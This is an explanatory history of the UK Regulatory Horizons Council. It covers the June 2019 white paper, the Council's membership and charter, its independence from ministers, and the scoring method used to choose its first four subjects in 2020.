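# The UK Regulatory Horizons Council: its founding and mandate

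## The June 2019 white paper and the case for a new council

The Regulatory Horizons Council (RHC, or "the Council") is a committee of outside experts that advises the UK government on how regulation should change so that new technologies can come into use quickly and safely. It cannot make or change rules itself; ministers decide whether to act on its recommendations. On 11 June 2019, in BEIS's white paper (a statement of policy a government intends to carry out) *Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, the government promised to create the Council. The Council held its first full meeting fourteen months later.

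Theresa May created the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) in 2016 on becoming Prime Minister. According to Civil Service Quarterly's *Building our Industrial Strategy* (2017), it was the first department with industrial strategy "hard-wired" into its identity. The Better Regulation Executive (BRE), a unit of civil servants within BEIS, helped departments and regulators design and deliver regulation. It also ran the framework for the Business Impact Target, which the government was legally required to publish and which covered the effect of regulation on business. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) was a separate, independent body that checked the evidence and analysis behind proposed regulations. It had its own secretariat, though the attendance list in the RPC's *Minutes of RPC meeting* (2017) includes BRE officials. The BRE therefore already had experience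 of working alongside a committee of outsiders when BEIS proposed another one.

BEIS used "regulation" to mean the rules in legislation and the work of monitoring and enforcing them. It counted voluntary standards and incentives as alternatives to regulation, and it limited the white paper to the effects on business.

### The argument and its evidence

BEIS started from the premise that regulation can both help and hinder innovation. A rule can raise consumers' confidence in a new product or set a demanding goal that firms must innovate to meet. It can also block an idea outright or divert money from research to box-ticking.

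BEIS said that new products often arrive faster than governments can revise the rules, and that many of them fall under more than one department or regulator. Chris Carr, the director of the BRE, had called these problems "pacing" and "convergence" a month earlier in the slides for a talk, *Regulating for innovation* (Carr, 2019). As a result, firms with new products face obstacles that serve no purpose, while citizens rely on protections designed for older technology. Energy was one of the white paper's examples. Battery storage, smart heating controls and electric vehicles can all help to balance the electricity system, but the system's rules were written without them in mind.

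BEIS also pointed to international competition. Other countries were reforming their rules, and it quoted Nesta, a British innovation foundation, as calling anticipatory approaches to regulation "an increasingly important source of competitive advantage in the global economy". The summary of Nesta's *Renewing Regulation*, published in March 2019, however, uses the phrase in a forecast about the quality of regulatory practice in general.

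Much of this is assertion supported only by examples. BEIS cited a 2019 blueprint from Wellcome, the research charity, for the sentence about needless obstacles and outdated protections, but cited nothing for the claim that innovation often outpaces regulation. It based its case for urgency on two survey figures, neither of which supports that case quite as strongly as BEIS suggested.

The first was that only 29% of businesses thought the government's approach to regulation helped innovative products and services reach the market efficiently. The figure comes from BEIS's *Business Perceptions Survey 2018* (2018). The contractor, OMB Research, telephoned 2,001 businesses between February and April 2018, spoke in each to the person responsible for legal and compliance issues, and weighted the answers to match private-sector employers across the UK. The method looks sound. But opinion was split,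 and many businesses were indifferent: 31% disagreed with the statement, 23% neither agreed nor disagreed, and the remaining sixth or so did not know or thought the question did not apply to them. The figure also cannot show that things were getting worse, because the 2016 survey had no such question. Later surveys do not help much either, because the wording on innovation changed in 2020, according to the UK government's *Business Perceptions Survey 2024 technical report*.

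One result of the 2018 survey fits awkwardly with the white paper. Firms that had recently launched new products or entered new markets were less likely than other firms to name complying with regulation as their greatest challenge, and more likely to name finance, staff or customers. This doesn't refute BEIS, since a firm that regulation had deterred from innovating would not be in the innovative group. Among firms that named regulation as their greatest challenge, 17% had started offering something new in the past year, against 27% of all firms, but the direction of causation cannot be determined from the survey.

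The second figure, which BEIS took from the consultancy PA Consulting, was that 92% of businesses expected to suffer if regulators did not keep pace with disruptive change over the next two to three years. BEIS described the harm as "a negative impact" in one chapter and as lost revenue in another. The summary of PA Consulting's *Re-thinking Regulators* refers to lost revenue. Consultancy.uk's *Regulators must 'be bold' and embrace innovation* (2018) reports a sample of 500 regulated businesses and an average expected loss of 8% of revenue.

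The 92% figure came from asking firms what would happen if their regulators failed to evolve, and few were likely to answer that they would benefit. The same firms were fairly content with how their regulators were doing: 45% saw them as enabling innovation and another 24% as driving it, while a little over a quarter saw them as blocking it. The firms were already regulated, and nearly all expected to lose trade to newcomers within five years, so their interests may have differed from those of the start-ups that BEIS wanted to help. The 92% figure shows that regulated firms thought their regulators' ability to adapt mattered to them, but not that regulators were failing. Yet in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2019), it is the one figure the government offered Parliament as proof that "the need for reform is urgent".

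### Six challenges

BEIS sorted the work ahead into six challenges:

1. to reform regulation early, "on the front foot", as technology changes;
2. to make the system flexible and focused on outcomes, so that legislation sets the goal and leaves firms to find the means;
3. to allow more testing and trialling of innovations under regulators' supervision;
4. to help innovators find their way through the rules and comply with them;
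5. to talk with society and industry about how to regulate new technology;
6. to work with other countries on lowering regulatory barriers to trade in innovative products.

The Council was meant to address the first. BEIS had separate measures for most of the others, including a pilot "innovation test" for new legislation, a possible extension of the £10 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund, a digital guide for businesses and a partnership with the World Economic Forum. The Council also had a small role under two of the other headings. Under the fourth heading, regulators' advice services for innovators would give it their data so that it could see where firms were getting stuck. Under the fifth, it would tell the government which technologies needed wider public discussion.

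### Where the idea came from

The promise of an "agile approach" to regulation goes back to the Industrial Strategy, which the government published in November 2017. *Govt sets sights on industry 'horizon'* (Evans, 2017) reported that the strategy also promised a Ministerial Working Group on Future Regulation to help the government with horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of developments that may affect policy.

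Ten months later the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the Prime Minister, took this further in a letter to Theresa May, *Reforming the governance of technological innovation* (2018). Its diagnosis, close to the one BEIS later adopted, was that regulators are responsible for particular sectors and may have little reason to think about new technologies, so they react late or unintentionally discourage innovation. It added that when a technology crosses sectors, regulators can miss opportunities even if each is doing its own job well.

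The first of the letter's four recommendations, however, was a horizon-scanning function for regulation inside the BRE. Its staff would alert the government and regulators to advances in science and their broad regulatory implications, and would flag ethical questions that called for expert study or public engagement. This covered nearly everything the Regulatory Horizons Council later had to do, but the Council for Science and Technology wanted civil servants to do the work, not an independent committee. It also wanted the BRE to lead on all four recommendations.

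Greg Clark, the Business Secretary, accepted the idea in much the same form. Clark (2018) replied that he had asked UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, and the Government Office for Science to set up a "strategic horizon-scanning function" with the BRE. He mentioned in passing that some regulators, such as the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, already had independent horizon-scanning panels. Within the next eight months, the function inside the BRE became a panel outside it. BEIS did not explain the change in the white paper, and Carr's slides of May 2019 list all six challenges but do not mention a council.

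Nesta may have had some influence here. Its paper *Renewing Regulation* set out six principles for "anticipatory regulation": regulators should be inclusive, future-facing, proactive, iterative, outcomes-based and experimental. It also suggested an "independent panel" that would meet at intervals and point out where the government should act. But this panel would include ministers and senior officials alongside regulators and outside experts, and might have small budgets to hand out, so it was rather different from the Council. Nesta was also unenthusiastic about new institutions, writing that the underlying problems called for new regulatory practices and "not just (or always)" new bodies.

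The Innogen Institute, which studies how governments handle new technologies, also claims to have contributed to the white paper. Its co-director Joyce Tait, who later joined the Council, led a 2017 report on proportionate and adaptive governance of innovative technologies (PAGIT). Innogen Institute's *Joyce Tait joins the Regulatory Horizons Council* (2020) credits PAGIT with contributing to the white paper. BEIS cited PAGIT once in the white paper, on when to introduce regulation, in a passage unrelated to the Council. Tait herself is the stronger link. She was a member of the Council for Science and Technology, and Innogen Institute's *Innogen research contributes to UK plans for future governance of innovation* (2018) describes her as a key contributor to that council's initiative.

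### The Council as first proposed

BEIS gave the Council three tasks. It would scan the horizon for new technologies and trends, starting from existing government work. It would then work with innovators, regulators, civil society and others to identify high-potential products, services and business models, and to assess their broad implications for people, business and the environment. Finally, it would advise the government on broad priorities for reform, which could mean introducing, changing or repealing rules, or using voluntary standards instead.

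The council's main product would be a regular report on innovation across the whole economy, with recommendations on what to reform first. BEIS did not say how often the report would appear. The government could also commission "deep dives", reports on the regulatory implications of one area of innovation. The members would be independent experts in regulation and innovation, supported by civil servants.

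The Council's advice would go to the Ministerial Working Group on Future Regulation, and the government would publish it. The group had first met on 23 October 2018, chaired by Clark. The UK government's *Business Secretary hosts first cross-government working group on future regulation* (2018) lists twelve members: the secretaries of state for business, health, transport and digital affairs, four junior ministers, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, the chair of the RPC and two BEIS officials. The group planned to meet quarterly, and its remit included commissioning reform proposals from departments and trying to resolve problems that crossed their boundaries. An advisory committee could not do these things alone, so the design relied heavily on the group. BEIS said that the group would oversee a "joined-up" government response, but set no deadline for one and did not require any department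 to act.

BEIS also had to explain how the Council would fit among existing advisers. The Council would advise on which reforms should come first. The BRE would keep helping departments and regulators design and deliver them, and the RPC would keep testing the evidence once there was a proposal. The Government Office for Science and the Council for Science and Technology already did horizon scanning across science and technology. The new Council would draw on their findings and push departments and regulators to improve their own scanning.

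BEIS treated the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as the government's main adviser on how to govern data and artificial intelligence (AI), and expected detailed recommendations from it, while the Regulatory Horizons Council would look "more widely across the economy as a whole". The division was less clear in practice because AI was being used within other industries. The Council for Science and Technology had named data and AI in medicine among the first subjects for its proposed horizon-scanning function, and had noted that the Centre's remit also included horizon scanning. BEIS did not say which body would handle subjects such as AI in medicine.

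### What contemporaries said

Clark launched the plan at London Tech Week. In the UK government's *Regulation rulebook rewritten to ensure UK leads tech revolution and empowers consumers* (2019), he promised a regulatory system that would keep pace with technologies from personalised medicine to self-steering ships. Harry Armstrong, who led Nesta's work on future technologies, particularly welcomed the Council. In his statement for Nesta, he hoped it would bring leadership and expertise to problems that no single regulator is responsible for. He also wanted citizens as well as experts involved in making the rules, and more money for regulators' skills. BEIS had given the Council only a limited role in public engagement, in which it could say where engagement was needed but departments and regulators would run it.

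The law firm Osborne Clarke raised the sharpest doubt in *Optimising UK regulation for digital transformation* (2019), arguing that more consultation and more governmental bodies would not help regulation adapt faster. It observed that everybody already knew regulation had to adapt, and that the hard part was doing it fast enough. The firm still thought it sensible to decide which reforms should come first and to have someone take a view across the whole of government.

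The objection has some force, because the Council would add a stage to the process. A recommendation would have to pass from the Council to a group of ministers that met four times a year, then to a department, and often on to Parliament. BEIS implied that good early choices would save more time than the extra stage took. That is possible, but BEIS offered no evidence for it. Nesta had warned in March that spotting opportunities and challenges early was "ultimately pointless" unless the government and regulators could also respond quickly. It had proposed setting money aside for this purpose, but the white paper gave the Council none.

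## Setting up the Council: members, staff and charter, 2019–2020

Officials began work on the Council two months after the white paper, before it had any members. They planned much of the method for choosing its subjects before it had a chair. Regulatory Horizons Council (2020), the support team's review of its own first year, covers August 2019 to August 2020. By October 2019 the team was looking for outside help. UK SBS (2019), which handled the purchase, invited suppliers to a meeting about a framework for ranking innovations by their potential benefit and the regulatory hurdles they faced. The Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy's briefing paper for the meeting, *Supplier Engagement Day*, gave an expected budget of £45,000 and set a deadline of 27 January 2020 for the finished framework. Civil servants would then decide with the contractor how much weight to give each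 measure.

### The chair and her other job

On 10 February 2020 the government named Cathryn Ross, regulatory affairs director at the telecoms company BT, as the first chair. The date comes from *Chair of new Regulatory Horizon Council announced* (2020), a reprint of the press release in the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation. The International Institute of Communications' short biography, *Cathryn Ross*, dates the appointment to January, which may be when ministers decided on it. Shortly before the announcement, City AM's *BT executive appointed by government to scrutinise tech regulation* reported that Andrea Leadsom, who had replaced Greg Clark as Business Secretary, had apparently approved the choice. The business minister Nadhim Zahawi formally appointed Ross, according to the UK government's *New expert group to boost UK innovation*.

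Ross had worked both for regulators and for a regulated company. An economist, she had worked at the Office of Rail Regulation, the Competition Commission and Oftel, the former telecoms regulator, before running Ofwat, which regulates water companies in England and Wales. According to Utility Week, she pushed at Ofwat for more engagement with customers and more attention to what companies delivered. She moved to BT at the start of 2018. BT's *Executive Committee departure* credits her with a key role in "resetting relations with Ofcom", which regulates BT.

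She kept her BT job while chairing the Council, as Total Telecom's *UK govt's upcoming Regulatory Horizons Council to be headed by BT exec* had reported she would. Both outlets raised a possible conflict of interest, since new technology affects many of BT's projects and investments. BEIS replied only that "strict codes" applied to all such appointments.

The Regulatory Horizons Council's *Register of Interests* (2023) sets out a later edition of the rules on declaring interests, which may differ in detail from the 2020 rules. Members had to tell a conflicts officer about any interest that might influence their judgement, or that a reasonable member of the public might think could influence it. This covered paid work, contracts, shareholdings, property, gifts and the interests of close relatives. Members had to make a full declaration at least once a year and report new interests as they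 arose. Those who broke the rules could face disciplinary action.

These rules rely on disclosure and do not bar employees of regulated companies. The Regulatory Horizons Council's minutes record that in October 2020 one member, Parag Vyas, reported becoming a director of Panitek Power, a renewable energy company that was seeking support through competitions run by Innovate UK, a public funder. Another, Matt Ridley, had joined the Innovation Expert Group. According to the minutes, the declaration process had mitigated the risks, but they give no details. They also do not record anyone leaving a discussion between August 2020 and January 2021.

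Ross's position probably caused little difficulty at first, because none of the Council's first four subjects was telecoms. It could have mattered more later. The Council's *Potential Priority Areas for the Council* (2020) listed wireless technologies, including 5G, in food, water and agriculture among possible future subjects. In January 2021 the Council also discussed signs from some of its studies that large companies preferred existing rules, even burdensome ones, because the rules held back smaller rivals. That evidence gave the Council reason to be careful about having a chair from Britain's biggest telecoms company.

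### The other five members

Ross was the only member for about six months. During that time she introduced the Council to people outside government, with BEIS officials observing. In May, at the Council's *Roundtable with technology entrepreneurs and investors* (2020), she described a regulatory system that would enable innovation and give people enough trust to adopt it. She added that the members would not have "answers to all the questions" and would work out recommendations with others. In June, at the *Roundtable on Research Commercialisation* (2020), she argued that the Council could look at technologies more broadly because it had no existing institution's point of view.

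Alok Sharma, the third Business Secretary to deal with the project, appointed five members for two years. The Innogen Institute reported the appointments on 16 September 2020, but all five had already attended the first full meeting on 14 August. According to the Council's later announcement of Ross's successor, Ridley's term would end in August 2022, which is consistent with a start in August 2020.

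Andy Greenfield had perhaps the most direct experience of bringing a contested technology into use. He led a genetics research group. According to MRC Harwell's *Dr Andy Greenfield appointed member of the Regulatory Horizons Council*, he had spent nine years on the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility treatment and embryo research. He chaired two panels there on the safety and effectiveness of mitochondrial donation, or "three-person IVF". He had also chaired a working group on the ethics of genome editing.

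Alastair Denniston was an eye specialist at University Hospitals Birmingham. Birmingham Health Partners' *Regulation matters* describes how he worked on testing AI for medical use and led the AI theme at its Centre for Regulatory Science and Innovation. Joyce Tait had long studied how innovators, regulators and the public affect one another, and BEIS had cited her work on adaptive governance in the white paper. Ridley, a writer and businessman, sat in the House of Lords and on its Science and Technology Committee. Vyas ran his own firm, PV10 Consult, and his later entry in the register lists him as a fellow of the Institution of Engineering and Technology.

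Ross had said in May that the Council was recruiting from several fields, including academia and entrepreneurship. Its membership leaned towards health and the life sciences, in which Denniston, Greenfield and Tait all had experience. Of the Council's first four subjects, this suited genetic technologies and medical devices better than fusion energy and drones. No member held a post in a consumer or campaigning organisation, so the Council would have to get the views of such groups from outside.

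### Staff and money

The Council's staff were civil servants in a team inside the BRE. Samuel Omolade led the team. Sarah Montgomery, the deputy director responsible for it, also oversaw EU and international work. Nine people took part in the team's review in August 2020. Chris Carr, the director of the BRE, attended the Council's first meeting and another in January 2021.

Ross told the RPC that the team would also support the delivery of the Council's recommendations. This was a practical advantage because officials who had worked on a proposal could then press for it inside Whitehall, but the same officials served both the Council and the department it advised.

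The Council's funding was uncertain from the start. In August 2020 members discussed finding partners who could lend staff or perhaps pay for some of the work. In October they discussed how to evaluate the Council's performance, partly to have evidence for future funding decisions. In December they discussed BEIS's business planning, the outcome of the Spending Review (the Treasury's division of money between departments) and the effect of "mobilised" members of the RHC. These were probably staff who had moved to urgent work elsewhere, since the RPC's secretariat had been at about 75% of its normal staffing in May, mainly because of the pandemic. In January 2021 the Council heard that it remained a priority for the BRE.

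The Council needed outside help because its resources were limited, but the organisations best placed to help could also have an interest in its advice. At the June roundtable Melanie Calvert, the director of the Birmingham centre where Denniston led the AI theme, noted that academic centres could do some of the research for "deep dives", the Council's name for studies of one technology or theme. By January 2021 the Council was discussing joint work with Birmingham Health Partners, to which the centre belonged. Members agreed that they had to be transparent about real and perceived conflicts of interest and that such collaborations needed proper arrangements.

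### Relations with the RPC and ministers

Ross met the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) before her Council was complete. According to the RPC's *Minutes of 11 May 2020 Committee meeting (public)* (2020), those present saw the RPC's role as examining how existing regulation was working and the Council's as asking how it might work better. Ross said the Council could look across regulators' separate sectors "without changing the institutional architecture". She called it an attempt to build "forward-looking self-disruption" into regulation.

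Stephen Gibson, interim chair of the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), visited the Council the following January and proposed regular updates and possible joint work. The RPC assessed how departments had considered innovation, but that assessment did not count towards a "red rating", its mark for analysis that is not fit for purpose. A department could therefore neglect innovation without receiving a red rating, which left useful work for the Council.

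Lord Callanan, a BEIS minister, attended the Council's meeting on 19 November 2020. The minutes record unattributed advice that changes to primary legislation (Acts of Parliament) would be hard to obtain because parliamentary time was short. The Council put this first in its list of actions. The advice gave members a reason to favour changes that ministers or regulators could make without a new Act. At the same meeting, representatives of the UK's standards and accreditation bodies explained that the government can accept compliance with a standard as a way of meeting a legal requirement, provided existing law is flexible enough to allow it.

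Working across departments was harder. In January 2021 the Council raised the problem with James Phillips and Alex Hickman, two special advisers to the Prime Minister, who offered to help when the Council met obstacles. Officials were also planning a "Challenge Group" of people from across Whitehall to act as a sounding board. The Ministerial Working Group on Future Regulation, which was meant to coordinate the government's response, does not appear in the minutes of the Council's first five meetings. The advisers' help was a weaker arrangement than a ministerial group because it depended on their staying interested and in post.

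### What the charter required

The charter sets out the Council's purpose and the obligations the Council and the government had to each other. The original doesn't seem to be public, and its date is unclear. The available version dates from July 2023, when the Council belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its version history lists only one change, the replacement of BEIS's name with DSIT's. The clause on staff was probably changed too, because it refers to a Technology Innovation Regulation Directorate, whereas in 2020 the staff belonged to the BRE. But the main terms appear to be original.

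The Council's objective in the charter followed the purpose set out in the white paper. The charter required the Council to base its advice on "strong evidence and/or expert advice", which allowed members to rely on expert judgement where evidence was limited, as it often is for a technology that hardly anyone uses yet.

The Council had five functions. The first four, which came largely from the white paper, were to scan the horizon, prioritise innovations with high potential benefit, identify the broad reforms these needed and recommend priorities to the government. The fifth was to monitor the government's progress on the Council's recommended reforms and evaluate the impact of its recommendations. This function did not appear in the white paper, the October 2019 briefing for suppliers or the announcement of Ross's appointment. It made the Council responsible for judging its own success,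 and gave it a reason to return to a subject after publishing a report, which could help to stop ministers from quietly dropping a recommendation.

Two definitions gave the Council a broad remit. One defined "regulatory reform" as any activity connected with changing legislation, rules or guidance, from consultation and trials to implementation and evaluation. Advice to a regulator to rewrite its guidance therefore counted as much as a proposal for a new Act, and may have looked more promising after the November meeting.

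"Innovation" covered new processes as well as new products, and the examples included services and business models. The definition in officials' October 2019 briefing was narrower: the application of a technology, such as an AI-enabled device for the home, rather than AI in general. The entrepreneurs and investors whom Ross met in May liked this focus. In June, people who worked on commercialising research suggested that studying whole technologies could be more effective, because many technologies cross sectors. The charter allowed the Council to study either specific applications or whole technologies.

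The Council had to prepare a report with its recommendations for the Secretary of State at least every 24 months, so a member could serve a full two-year term and see only one report. The Council planned to work much faster, in batches of about six months. It also had to consult openly with researchers, businesses, civil society, policymakers and regulators, and to help build consensus. In October 2020 members agreed that dissenting views were important to their work, but that they would try to reach agreement and the chair would step in if they could not agree on a recommendation.

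### What the government promised

In return, the government would aim to publish each report within three months of receiving it, or up to six months if it gave reasons. It would respond formally to every recommendation, stating clearly whether it accepted or rejected each one. If it disagreed, it would explain why and, where appropriate, propose another way to enable the innovation. For recommendations it accepted, it would give timelines and say which of its commitments were new policies.

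These terms were firmer than anything in the white paper. The requirement to identify new policies was useful because departments could otherwise present existing work as action on the Council's advice. But the three- and six-month limits applied only to publishing the Council's reports, so the government could take as long as it liked to respond. It also controlled when a report came out, so a study of a pending decision could appear too late to influence it.

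### How independent was the Council?

The charter gave the Council "complete discretion to independently determine its work programme, methodologies and recommendations", subject to its remit letters and framework document. The government could use a remit letter to set priorities or limit the Council's scope, and the charter's only restriction on those limits was that the letter had to be public. Both sides had to agree the framework document, which would cover how the Council operated and its working relationship with the department. The Council's *About us* page lists neither a remit letter nor a framework document, though the government may still have written them.

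The Council could not compel anyone to act, and in practice this limited its freedom more than any formal rule did, because it gave the Council good reason to choose subjects that already interested departments. At their first meeting, members included "the government of the day" among the audiences with whom their choices should resonate. The Council also had an open offer to take commissions from departments, which are more likely to use advice they have asked for. It accepted a commission on genetic technologies from a cross-government group. Departments' interests could therefore influence the Council's agenda without any remit letter, though this does not mean that ministers dictated its findings.

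The Council depended on civil servants, who under its charter organised its meetings and its contacts with outsiders and prepared its draft reports. Its six part-time members had other jobs and could hardly have done all this themselves. In January 2021 they agreed that the full Council should help with and challenge reports rather than draft them as a committee. How independent the Council remained depended on how closely members questioned the drafts.

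The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) had a more secure position than the Council. It was an advisory non-departmental public body, with a recognised status of its own at arm's length from BEIS, while the Council was an expert committee of the department. The RPC's *Framework Document* (2019) provided for the signatures of both its chair and the Secretary of State, and included a remit letter. For the 2017–2022 Parliament, the RPC also had the statutory task of checking the government's figures for the Business Impact Target. The law required the body doing this to be one that the Secretary of State considered independent of the Secretary of State. The RPC's secretariat also consisted of civil servants, but the head of the secretariat recruited them.

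Parliament also had a larger part in choosing the RPC's chair. When the government later selected Gibson for the permanent post, it invited a Commons committee to question him before the appointment, according to the UK government's *Stephen Gibson confirmed as preferred candidate for Chair of Regulatory Policy Committee*. The government had already appointed Ross when it announced her selection.

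Even so, the RPC was not fully independent of BEIS. The department held the RPC's budget, and the Secretary of State agreed its business plan and objectives. The RPC could comment on the system for making regulation but not publicly on other government policy. Unlike the RPC, the Council could choose its own subjects and recommend changes of policy. But the law required someone to do the RPC's job, whereas ministers could lawfully ignore the Council's advice.

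## How the Council chose its first subjects, 2019–2020

Before the Council's six members first met, officials and consultants had reduced a list of 542 innovations to 31 broad areas. The members then chose four subjects, partly for reasons the consultants' scoring had not covered.

### The six-week scan

In October and November 2019, BRE staff spent six weeks collecting innovations that seemed likely to reach the market within ten years. They set up Google News alerts for terms such as "emerging technology" and read technology blogs and magazines such as WIRED, New Scientist and The Economist. According to the Council's *RHC Horizon Scan Background*, they used no other sources. They did not draw on existing horizon scanning by other parts of government, although BEIS had said in the white paper that the Council would start from it.

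Officials accepted entries from any country or sector, including new processes and business models, but each entry had to be a technology with a known application. For each entry, they recorded the main technology, the sectors it might affect and the reliability of the source. They also estimated its Technology Readiness Level, a rating on a nine-point scale of how close a technology is to practical use.

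Officials recorded AI, big data and machine learning as the main technology in 109 of the 542 entries, or 20%. That share may partly reflect what journalists were writing about, since officials entered an innovation again each time they found it in another source. They published the spreadsheet as raw data and warned that it was only a snapshot.

### From 542 entries to 44 groupings

BEIS hired the consultancy Steer Economic Development (Steer-ED) to rank the entries. Steer-ED won the work in a competition, according to Steer's *Advising on the prioritisation of future innovations for BEIS*. The consultants worked from December 2019 to April 2020, and BEIS's *The Prioritisation of Future Innovations* (2020) sets out their method. They had meant to score each innovation separately, but some entries described whole industries and others a single product, so they grouped the entries first.

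The consultants used topic modelling, a statistical technique that sorts texts by the words that tend to occur together. At first it did not distinguish technologies from their applications. For a drone that delivers food to homes, for example, it treated "drone" and "food" as the same kind of word. The consultants therefore separated the technology words from the rest, ran the analysis on each set and checked the results line by line. They identified 37 technologies and 31 applications. Of the 1,147 possible pairs, 151 contained at least one innovation, and these pairs, such as drones in agriculture, became the groupings.

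Steer-ED and BEIS drafted 28 metrics covering economic value, social value, regulation and uncertainty. They dropped five, including the effects on jobs and productivity, because they found too little evidence. Three consultants scored all 151 groupings on 12 of the remaining 23 metrics, after a short, time-limited literature search on each one. They were told to be optimistic and assume a "reasonable best-case scenario" in which any obstacles to adoption could be overcome.

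From these scores they calculated three marks out of five:

- **Economic:** they estimated the world market in 2025, 2030 and 2050, filled in the years between, discounted future value by 3.5% a year, and multiplied the total by the share the UK might win. Where they had no better figure they used 4%, the UK's share of world GDP.
- **Social:** they added up the estimated value to the UK in 2050 of benefits to health, the environment, decarbonisation and safety.
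- **Regulatory:** they judged how much value the government could add by changing incentives, constraints and technical standards, counted "high" as 5, "medium" as 3 and "low" as 1, and took the average.

The overall score was the average of the three marks. The consultants then scored the top 44 groupings on the other 11 metrics. They stopped at 44 because the next 25 were tied.

The formula favoured technologies that were close to use. The consultants multiplied their economic and social benefits by 0.83 but those of early-stage technologies by only 0.17, so an early-stage technology needed nearly five times the benefits to get the same mark. The regulatory average also favoured groupings with medium potential in all three kinds of change, which scored 3, over those with high potential in one kind and none in the others, which scored 1.7.

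### The weights agreed in April 2020

For the second round, Steer-ED built a spreadsheet in which users could set their own weights. Representatives of the Council, BEIS, UK Research and Innovation and the Government Office for Science met by teleconference in April 2020 to agree the weights. Ross was still the Council's only member, so the five members who joined later had no say in them.

The initial weighting gave a third of the score each to economic benefit, social benefit and regulation. Some participants wanted to keep equal weights because they were the easiest to justify. Others argued that a body concerned with regulation should focus most on where changing the rules would help. The group agreed to give regulation half the score and the two kinds of benefit the other half.

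Within social benefits, they gave health and safety each twice the weight of environment and of decarbonisation, because the two environmental measures overlapped. Within regulation, they gave equal weight to two measures, the scope for adding value and the novelty of the regulation required. They dropped the other two, how well existing rules worked and how much harm could follow if regulators did nothing. They also switched off discounting and the penalty for poor information, reasoning that a council meant to look ahead should not favour benefits that were near or certain.

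An invented grouping, robots that lay pipes underground, illustrates how the weights work. Suppose it scores 2 out of 5 for economic benefit. Its social scores are 1 for health, 4 for environment, 4 for decarbonisation and 2 for safety. On regulation, it scores 5 for scope, 3 for novelty, 1 for problems with existing rules and 1 for harm from inaction. The table shows the changes one after another, leaving out discounting and assuming weights of 25% each for economic and social benefit.

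| Weights | Economic | Social | Regulatory | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights throughout | 2.00 | 2.75 | 2.50 | 2.42 |
| Regulation raised to half | 2.00 | 2.75 | 2.50 | 2.44 |
| Social benefits weighted 2:1:1:2 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.50 | 2.33 |
| Two regulatory measures dropped | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.00 | 3.08 |

The last line is 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2.33 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.08. The result here depends heavily on the choice of regulatory measures and hardly at all on giving regulation half the weight. The score of a grouping with badly outdated rules and serious risks from inaction would move in the opposite direction.

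BEIS found similar results when it tested the real scores. Raising the weight on regulation mostly changed the order within the top 20, and the new social ratio made almost no difference. But dropping the two regulatory measures pushed some groupings out of the top 20, including those involving drones and 3D printing. Removing the discounting and uncertainty adjustments brought in more distant technologies, such as hyperloop (high-speed travel in low-pressure tubes).

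However, the decision to stop penalising distant and uncertain technologies came after the consultants had used discounting and the readiness multiplier to pick the 44, and they had scored novelty only for those. Changing the weights could not bring back a promising early-stage technology that had been eliminated in the first round.

### The ranking and its limits

Eight of the top 20 groupings under the April weights were in transport, including four of the top five. Driver-assistance systems in vehicles ranked first. Four groupings were in food, water and agriculture, and four were in space and scientific research. BEIS added 11 more groupings after testing other weights, making a long list of 31.

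Health accounted for about a third of the innovations in the scan but for only two of the 31 groupings, pharmacology in medical treatment (9th) and computing in medical diagnosis (13th). Steer-ED attributed this to rigid health regulation and to health innovations having narrower benefits than, for example, transport innovations, which also affect safety and the environment. But rigid rules may be a good reason for a body like the Council to take an interest. Health's low ranking may be partly because the formula rewarded breadth, and it is weak evidence that reform in health would achieve little.

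Steer-ED called the exercise a "proof of concept" and acknowledged its weaknesses. The scan probably favoured newsworthy innovations, the scorers might have interpreted the metrics differently, and the study took no account of COVID-19 or the trade negotiations after Brexit. The most serious problem was that the evidence was weakest on the scope for changing regulation, which the workshop had just made half of each final score. The consultants often found little or nothing on it.

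BEIS treated the ranking as provisional. Officials took all 31 groupings forward and gathered more evidence by talking to people who knew the fields. This was sensible, but it meant that a grouping's exact position in the top 20 no longer mattered much.

### What outsiders added

Ross discussed the emerging priorities at three roundtables. In May 2020, technology entrepreneurs and investors said the draft list leaned too heavily towards hardware. They suggested subjects including financial technology, digital identity and AI in healthcare. Mark Gillan of Innovate UK pointed out that regulators had cleared ventilators in three and a half weeks during the pandemic instead of the usual three years or more. Samuel Omolade, who led the Council's staff, asked for "wildcard priorities" that the scan might have missed. In June, people who worked on commercialising research proposed synthetic biology,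 hydrogen fuel cells for transport, carbon capture and quantum technology.

Participants in the July meeting, who included specialists in public engagement, made a more basic criticism. They thought the list focused too much on benefits and should also give weight to downsides, according to the Regulatory Horizons Council's *Public Engagement Virtual Roundtable* (2020). They also suggested discarding technologies that did no more than existing ones, and looking at other ways of solving the same problems. The criticism about downsides was fair, because the two regulatory measures that dealt with potential harm had been dropped in April, leaving a final ranking that rewarded possible benefits without subtracting anything for risk.

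The same group discussed the public debate over genetically modified food. Officials had focused on narrow technical risks, while the public also wanted to know who would benefit and what counted as natural. Some participants blamed this more on a failure to listen than on a failure to consult. The point became more relevant a month later, when the Council took on genetic technologies.

Between June and September the Council also interviewed 31 experts about the decade ahead, partly to pick up unlikely but important developments that a scan of the news would miss. It used "7 Questions", a technique Shell pioneered for scenario planning. The Regulatory Horizons Council's *The Future of Technological Innovations and the role of Regulation* (2021) presents the answers as unchecked opinions and notes that some interviewees were Council members. The interviews helped inform the Council's priorities,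 but some may have taken place after it chose its first four subjects.

One interviewee wanted the government to "pick winners". The Council replied that governments had a mixed record at this and would do better to create the conditions for success. This reply was a little awkward because the Council had just used a ranking of technologies by their potential, though choosing which rules to review is less risky than choosing which firms to fund.

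### The decision of 14 August 2020

At its first full meeting, the Council approved the plan to work in six-month batches, or "tranches". For the first tranche, it chose genetic technologies, fusion energy, medical diagnostic devices and drones. It soon widened diagnostic devices to medical devices in general, and it usually called drones "unmanned aircraft" to include vehicles such as pilotless air taxis.

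The Council took up genetic technologies through a commission from a cross-government group on gene editing. None of the 31 groupings had genetic engineering as its technology. The members accepted the commission because they saw large potential benefits and plenty of scope for reform. Leaving the EU also created an opportunity, since many in the field blamed EU rules for discouraging new products.

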